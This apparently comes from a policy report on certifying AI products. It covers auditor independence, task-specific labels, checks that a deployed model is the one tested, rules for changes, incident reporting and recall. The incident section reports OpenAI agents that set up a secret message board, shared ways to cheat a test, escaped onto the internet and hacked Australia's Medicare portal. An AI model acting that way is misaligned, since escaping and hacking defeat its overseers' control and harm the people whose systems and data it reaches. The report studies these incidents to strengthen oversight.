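Accreditation has the same weakness. An outside body checks that an auditor is competent and has rules on impartiality, which keeps out unqualified auditors but doesn't change what a competent one can earn by being lenient. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the accreditor is at least separate from the scheme's commercial interests, whereas AIUC accredits the auditors for its own certificate.

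A public overseer could do more, especially if it repeated some of the auditors' work. In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress created an overseer for the auditors of listed companies. It decides who may audit them, investigates bad audits and imposes fines, although companies still choose and pay their auditors. If an AI auditor falsified five reports in a year, an overseer that re-examined a random 20% of all reports would have a 67% chance of picking at least one of the five.

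Pooled fees and random assignment address the conflict of interest directly. Makers of health apps could pay into a fund according to their revenue, and the fund could pay a testing body chosen at random. This requires enough qualified bodies. Many firms could learn to test a booking app, but very few can assess a frontier developer, and those few need months to understand how the developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors must first learn a client's books. A regulator might assign a team to each frontier developer for three years and let the developer object only if the team also works for a rival.

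Cooling-off periods limit when auditors can take jobs with developers. In AI, the prospect of such a job may influence auditors more than fees do. An evaluator who hopes to join a leading developer next year has a good reason not to annoy it. American law bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top executives worked for the firm on the company's audit within the past year. A long ban on moving from auditor to developer would worsen the shortage of AI auditors, since fewer people would take a job that shut them out of the best-paid employers. A one-year ban for the people who lead audits seems a reasonable compromise.

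AIUC's founders argue that financial risk keeps insurers honest, because they would bear the losses from an agent they had wrongly certified. The argument is fairly strong for the example assistant's payments, since a user who loses $500 will notice and file a claim.

An insurer's incentive to prevent harm is much weaker for medical advice. Suppose an app misses 25 heart attacks a year, each causing an average of $1 million of harm, for a total of $25 million. If families make successful claims for only 2% of this, because most never learn that the app was to blame, the insurer pays $500,000 and has a financial reason to prevent only that loss. An insurer can also accept a dangerous product and charge more for it. And insurance policies usually have a maximum payout, so a catastrophe that causes ten times that amount of harm costs the insurer no more than one that just reaches it.

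For health apps, the Gujarat package looks better than any of these remedies alone. A regulator would also have to suspend symptom advice in apps that fail. Otherwise, their makers may respond as the factories only slightly over the limit did.

### What a label should state

Even an accurate certificate can mislead people. Desai warns that customers might mistake a narrow finding for a broad endorsement of a product, and companies have an incentive to encourage that mistake. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, announced its AIUC-1 certificate with a quotation from Desai praising "some of the most rigorous technical testing we've seen". An auditor who appears in a client's advertising is in a poor position to warn people about what the audit left out.

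Buyers can also read too much into a badge's name. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, lets companies with an AIUC-1 certificate display a "Trustmark" in its public registry, and expects this to help buyers judge how trustworthy a company's agents are. A buyer could easily assume the mark covers every agent the company sells.

MLCommons is stricter about its grades. Its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* require a company that advertises its grade to name the language, the benchmark and its version, the exact system tested and the date the company looked up the result. Companies may not publish practice results, compare grades from different versions or imply that MLCommons endorses them. These rules are good, but someone who reads that a chatbot was "Very Good" on the English benchmark still won't know that the test had no follow-up questions, or that the grade is a comparison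 with two small models.

Car safety ratings are the best argument for simple labels. MLCommons notes that in one large market, the share of cars with a five-star rating rose over several decades from almost nothing to more than 86%. Few buyers knew or needed to know how the crash tests worked. However, a car's frame stays the same after the test, while a chatbot may change every week. Most drivers also face similar kinds of crash, but one person may use a chatbot for recipes while another asks it about chest pain.

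A label for an AI product should therefore name a task. One for the example assistant might look like this:

| Item | Label |
|---|---|
| Task | Advising emergency care when adults describe a heart attack in English |
| Result | Missed 5 of 10,500 test cases; the limit is 1 in 1,000 |
| Earlier attempts | Failed once, in March, with 19 misses |
| Not covered | Children, other languages, payments, privacy |
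| Version | 4.2 |
| Expires | After three months, or when the maker changes the model, instructions or filter |
| Tester | Picked by lot and paid from a common fund |

Listing earlier attempts would make shopping for a favourable result much less useful. Marketing departments would most want to remove the statement of what the test did not cover, so the regulator should set its wording and type size.

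A woman using a symptom checker for a tight chest at eleven at night won't read a seven-line label. The full label is more useful to those who choose products for many others, such as insurers, clinics and app store operators. If app stores refused to list symptom checkers without a valid label, she would have some protection without reading anything.

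## Checking that the product in use is the one that was tested

The example assistant is labeled "Version 4.2", but the woman with the tight chest can't tell whether that version is answering her. The app on her phone mainly displays the conversation. The model, its instructions and the emergency filter run on the company's servers, where an engineer can change any of them in minutes without her downloading anything.

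Suppose the approved model misses one heart attack in 1,000, and the maker saves money by sending one conversation in ten to a cheaper model that misses one in 50. The app now misses about one in 345, but the label still shows 4.2 and the user sees the same screens.

Users have already encountered changes like this. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on altered instructions on the social network X. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on a medical exam through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Of 24 resold models, 11 failed a test of whether they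 were the model the reseller claimed. The maker of the example assistant could be a victim too, because it licenses its model from another company.

### Attestation

In attestation, hardware signs a statement of exactly which software it is running. Attestation depends on a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different fingerprint.

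Apple has used attestation since 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone to handle itself. Simplified, the process in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* has five steps:

1. Apple publishes the fingerprint of each version of its server software in a public log. It can't remove an entry without outsiders noticing.
2. When a server starts, secure hardware takes a fingerprint of the code that the server loads.
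3. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a key that nobody can copy out of it.
4. The phone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in the log.
5. If the fingerprint is there, the phone encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can read it. If not, the phone sends nothing.

Apple also promises to publish the software itself within 90 days, so that researchers can inspect what each fingerprint identifies. In 2026 it extended the system to Google's data centres, which use NVIDIA chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that, for components that could leak users' data, attestation there relies on at least two independent hardware vendors. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

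Apple built this system for privacy. Its log lists the software Apple approved, but not whether that software gives good advice. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to connect a test score to the model in use. An auditor loads a secret test, and a developer loads a secret model, into a sealed part of a computer that neither can look into. The computer runs the test and publishes a signed record of the score, with fingerprints of the model and the test. Later, every answer comes with signed evidence that it came from the model with that score.

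The prototype built by Schnabl and colleagues ran a small model and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip. If the example assistant's users have 10 million conversations a year of 1,000 tokens each, the prototype would cost $580,000 a year instead of $12,000. It also produced fewer than two tokens a second, which is too slow for someone who may need an ambulance. They expect a version on newer graphics chips to cost perhaps five times the ordinary price, or about $60,000 a year here, which the maker could afford.

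Attestation covers only what the hardware fingerprints. If the server fetches its instructions from a database after it starts, the maker can tell the model to favour partner clinics and the fingerprint will stay the same. Approval should therefore require the fingerprinted software to include the model, instructions and filter. The phone's operating system or the testing body should do the check in step 4, because a dishonest maker could write an app that skips it.

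Users must also trust the hardware. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA's documentation for a widely used AI chip excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its protection. This is a weakness if the company under suspicion keeps the servers in its own building. Even a strong cryptographic system relies partly on an ordinary audit. Apple, for example, photographs server components at high resolution before sealing each machine, and a third party observes part of the process. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) shows that Ernst & Young examined the company's controls over how it sets up the servers for the year to April 2026.

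### Comparing the answers with a reference copy

A tester can also look for substitution without the provider's help, by sending the same questions to the service and to a trusted copy of the model and checking whether the two sets of answers follow the same pattern. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied this method to four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Of 31 commercial services, 11 gave answers with a different pattern from the models Meta had released. A provider might have compressed the model to save money or added a hidden watermark, so a difference did not always mean a different model.

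Providers that want to cheat can make a swapped model much harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained software to tell a model's text from that of a compressed copy, and the software was right about half the time, no better than guessing. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Asking the model its name doesn't help, because the provider can instruct it to give a false one.

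Honest providers also change a model's answers by choosing settings such as how randomly it picks its words, usually without telling anyone. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, distinguishes these changes from a substitute model by having the reference copy measure how surprising each answer is. An unusual setting makes all the answers a little more or less surprising, while a substitute model produces a few that remain very surprising after correcting for the overall shift. The method counts these and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest service would produce.

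With 200 requests, which took less than 16 cents in fees, the method usually detected a provider that swapped the model in 10% of conversations. It did so at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials with different substitutes and settings. Adapted versions of two earlier tests, including Gao and colleagues', never detected these swaps in the main trials once the researchers allowed for the same honest variation.

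The method has a serious weakness, though. In one trial, it never detected a 10% swap when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. For a health app, an old release could be the most likely substitute, because it is already installed and doesn't have to be bought.

The highest false-alarm rate for an honest service was 6.9%, so testing that service weekly would produce more than three false alarms a year. An alarm should therefore lead to a closer inspection, not automatic suspension. Repeating the test may not help, because the unusual setting that caused the false alarm will still be there.

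*API-TAIL* needs a copy of the model, which the developer of a closed model would have to lend to the testing body. Without a copy, a tester can still compare a service's current replies with its earlier ones. Chauvin and colleagues sent services the single letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities they returned for the first token of the reply. Over more than four months, they monitored 189 services and found 37 likely changes. Hourly checks of one model would cost about 14 cents a year. However, only 23% of the services they could reach on a popular platform returned these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the text of the replies. It looks for questions to which the model is almost equally likely to give either of two replies, since a small change to the model can then change which one it gives. The paper reports a trial on 131 services.

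These methods show that something has changed, but not whether the change matters. They may flag a provider's move to different chips in the same way as a switch to a worse model.

### Cryptographic proof

A provider could also use a zero-knowledge proof, which keeps the model secret, to show that a particular model produced an answer. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights (the numbers inside the model). With each answer, it then sends a proof that those weights produce that answer to the user's question. The proof contains the results of random checks on the calculation, which a cheating provider would almost certainly fail. Anyone can check the proof within seconds without trusting a chipmaker.

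Making the proof is the slow part. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, measured one layer of a small model and found that proving the calculation took 249 to 341 times as long as doing it. At that speed, proving one pass through the whole model for a text of about 2,000 tokens would take about 25 minutes. Older systems needed a new pass for every token of the answer. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a somewhat larger model.

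The time needed to produce a proof is falling quickly. In August 2026 a start-up called Attestable reported proving 53 tokens a second for a much larger model on one chip. At that rate, 1,000 tokens would take about 19 seconds. noze points out that the company has not named its proof system, so outsiders can't yet check how secure it is. The system also runs part of the model with less precise numbers than usual, so the testing body would have to test that version.

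The testing body may not need a proof for every answer. If the maker had to send a commitment to its calculation with each reply, the body could pick replies at random and demand proofs only for those. If the maker used the wrong model for 10% of replies, a random sample of 50 would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one it couldn't prove. At 25 minutes each, 50 proofs take 21 hours of computing. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that reduces the work further by revealing only the values along one path through the model. The method produces evidence in milliseconds, while a full proof for a similar model took 388 seconds. However, checking one path gives less certainty than proving the whole calculation.

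Xia and colleagues warn that a provider could produce a valid proof even after choosing weights that make a large model behave like a much smaller one. This would not help the maker of the example assistant if the testing body had tested exactly the weights in the commitment, because the model with those weights would have had to pass the heart-attack test. A larger gap for the app is that these proofs cover only the model's arithmetic, not the filter or the payment software.

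| Check | What it can show | What it relies on | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The server is running approved software | The chipmaker, and a fingerprint that covers every part | About five times ordinary running costs, by one estimate |
| Comparison of answers | The answers look like those of the approved model | A reference copy or past answers, and a provider that can't recognise the tester | Often less than a dollar per test |
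| Cryptographic proof | An answer came from particular weights | The mathematics and the software that implements it | Hundreds of times the original calculation in recent measurements |

For the example assistant, attestation is the best of the three because it can cover the instructions and the filter as well as the model. Weekly comparisons would cost little to add. But all three checks will still pass if the approved version, 4.2, misses heart attacks that begin with nausea and an aching back and so gives the woman bad advice.

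### Which changes should end an approval

Once a testing body can detect changes, it has to decide which ones matter. Brundage and colleagues propose that every certificate state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the product. A material change would automatically downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed it. They admit that nobody has agreed on how large a change must be to count as material. Financial auditors have rules of thumb for how big an error must be to matter, but a one-line change to a model's instructions can do more harm than a year of other updates.

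Since 2022, American law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration to approve planned changes to a medical device at the same time as the device itself. In guidance for AI software, the agency asks the maker to describe each planned change, explain how it will develop and test the change, and assess the risks. If the maker keeps to the plan, it can make the change without a new application. The device must keep its intended use, so a maker can't turn a tool for adults into one for children this way.

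The maker of the example assistant and its testing body might agree on these rules:

| Change | Effect on the approval |
|---|---|
| New opening hours for a clinic | None, if software checks the entry |
| Clearer wording on the booking screen | None, if a short test shows that emergency warnings still appear |
| Retrained emergency filter | The old version stays in use until the new one passes the heart-attack test |
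| New model from the developer | Approval does not carry over; all tests start again |
| An insurer offers the app to its older members | Approval does not cover them until the app passes a test with their mix of symptoms |

The insurer's decision doesn't change the software, so checking the software's fingerprint won't detect it. The maker would have to report it, which is one reason to give approvals an expiry date even if the code stays the same.

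Security repairs need an exception, because a maker should not have to wait two weeks for a test while criminals are exploiting a fault in its payment software. The maker should be free to switch off a function or return to an earlier approved version at once. It could also install an urgent repair if it told the testing body the same day. The approval would then lapse unless the repaired version passed within, say, two weeks.

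### Adding a payment tool

Suppose the example assistant can pay only clinics, through software that enforces the user's spending cap, and the maker wants to add a tool that pays pharmacies for home delivery. The model needs a description of the tool in its instructions, which it reads in every conversation, so the change could affect more than payments. For example, the assistant might offer to have aspirin delivered to someone who should be calling an ambulance.

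The review could go like this:

1. The new version's fingerprint isn't on the approved list, so users' phones continue to accept only version 4.2.
2. Programmers prove again that no payment can exceed the cap. Their old proof covered only payments to clinics. If each tool enforces its own $200 limit, a user could lose $400.
3. The testing body runs the usual 12,000 test payments through the new tool and allows no mistakes. Its staff also try to trick the assistant into paying a fake pharmacy.
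4. The body puts its 10,500 heart-attack conversations to the new version, and doctors read only those in which its advice differs from version 4.2's. If 1% differ, they read 105 conversations in about nine hours, which costs $1,300 instead of $130,000.

Version 4.2 missed 5 of the 10,500 test conversations, the most the test allows. If the new version misses those 5 and one more, it fails, even though every payment was correct. If the maker might have found the test conversations in its logs, the body also has to write new ones and pay for full grading.

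The maker could avoid most of this work with a better design. If the product gave the model the description of the pharmacy tool only after the user pressed a separate "order medicine" button, the instructions for giving advice would stay the same. If advice and payments also had separate fingerprints, the approval for advice could remain valid while the testing body examined the new tool. The maker could then release the tool in stages, beginning with small payments.

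### Learning about harm after release

No set of tests will find every fault, so a standard also needs a way to report problems to someone who can act on them. Reporting can be slow, as it was at OpenAI in 2026. By 16 October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. In one series of incidents, models taking a cybersecurity test set up a secret message board, swapped ideas for cheating and eventually broke out onto the internet. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), staff did not notice for weeks, and the agents broke out again two days after staff cleaned up the system.

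Researchers outside OpenAI identified some of the affected websites, according to *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026). Agents also reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to a German coding forum. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* says that OpenAI knew about the edits and chose not to disclose them because the event was "similar to the ones we'd shared". The company added that it was past time to define standards for sharing such incidents. It is right, but its decision is a good argument for letting someone else define them, because a second incident of the same kind is important evidence that the first repair failed.

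The best-documented case is the breach of a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and messages released by the Australian government:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
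| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review of billions of agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that the Australian agency keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

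OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. The prime minister said the company had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

A legal deadline of 15 days from discovery, like California's for critical safety incidents, would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before the email. But it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, and a company can avoid such a deadline by not looking for incidents. A standard should therefore require regular searches for incidents and count the deadline from when a competent company would have found one. It should also name an office that reads reports day and night, since the Australian government lost nine days after the email arrived.

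The agent that hacked Medicare was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so a certificate for ChatGPT would not have covered it. Companies should have to report incidents from across the whole company, even if an approval covers just one product.

Public reports should also contain enough detail to learn from. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR notes that such sources often give very little information about an incident, which makes it harder to judge how serious it was. Raw counts are also a bad way to compare companies, because a developer that publishes 21 incidents may be more careful than one that publishes none.

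### Harm that takes years to appear

Character.AI, which let people talk to invented companions, opened to the public in 2022. In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots killed himself. His mother sued the company that October, and other families followed. Character.AI did not stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots until November 2025.

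The harm the families described developed over weeks or months of conversation, so testing with single messages could not have found it. The company had records of the conversations, but parents often knew nothing until it was too late. A standard for companion chatbots would need to require the company to look for signs of dependence and self-harm among young users, and give parents, doctors and schools a direct way to report problems to the regulator.

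Lawsuits are a poor substitute because they start after the injury. They may also come too late for the company to pay damages. Character.AI, for example, declared bankruptcy in October 2026. In early December a buyer won its platform at auction, subject to court approval, and the company said the service would keep running. A trust standard should treat a sale like this as a material change, since the new owner may cut the staff who review dangerous conversations.

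### Suspension and recall

How quickly a company must report should depend on how many people could be hurt while the regulator waits. American medical device makers normally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury, and five working days when the public needs urgent protection. Suppose 100 million people use a health app and describe 50,000 heart attacks to it each year, and a bad update makes it miss 5% of them. It would miss about 100 in 15 days and about 7 in one day. With one million users, the same fault would cause about one miss in 15 days. A 24-hour deadline is reasonable for the large app, even if the first report is little more than a warning.

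A regulator also needs a rule for when to act. At a limit of one miss in 1,000, the large app would be expected to miss about one heart attack a week. Five or more confirmed misses in a week would happen by chance only about once in six years, so that many would justify suspending its symptom advice while doctors investigate. For the example assistant, which would be expected to miss one every two years, two in a month would be enough. Temporary suspension should need less evidence than permanent withdrawal, because more people could be harmed while the regulator waits for certainty.

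Suspending the app can also harm users, because some who would have got good advice from it might now get none. The regulator can reduce this harm by ordering the maker to return to the last approved version, or to replace the symptom advice with an instruction to call a doctor or an ambulance. Booking can continue if the fault doesn't affect it.

Software on a company's servers is easier to recall than a car, since one change reaches every user. Attestation would also make the recall easier to enforce. The regulator could add version 4.2's fingerprint to a list of withdrawn versions, and phones that checked the list would not send that version any data.

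None of this works for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The developer can remove the file from its website, but it can't delete the copies or even find out who has them. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it, and users can remove the safeguards from the old one. One advantage of open weights is that anyone with a copy can check its fingerprint to be sure the developer hasn't changed it.

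A regulator can still suspend an app built on a downloadable model, since the app has an owner and usually a server. But the model needs stricter testing before publication than one that stays on its developer's servers, particularly for dangers such as help with biological weapons. The tests should include attempts to remove the safeguards, because some people who download the model will try to do so.
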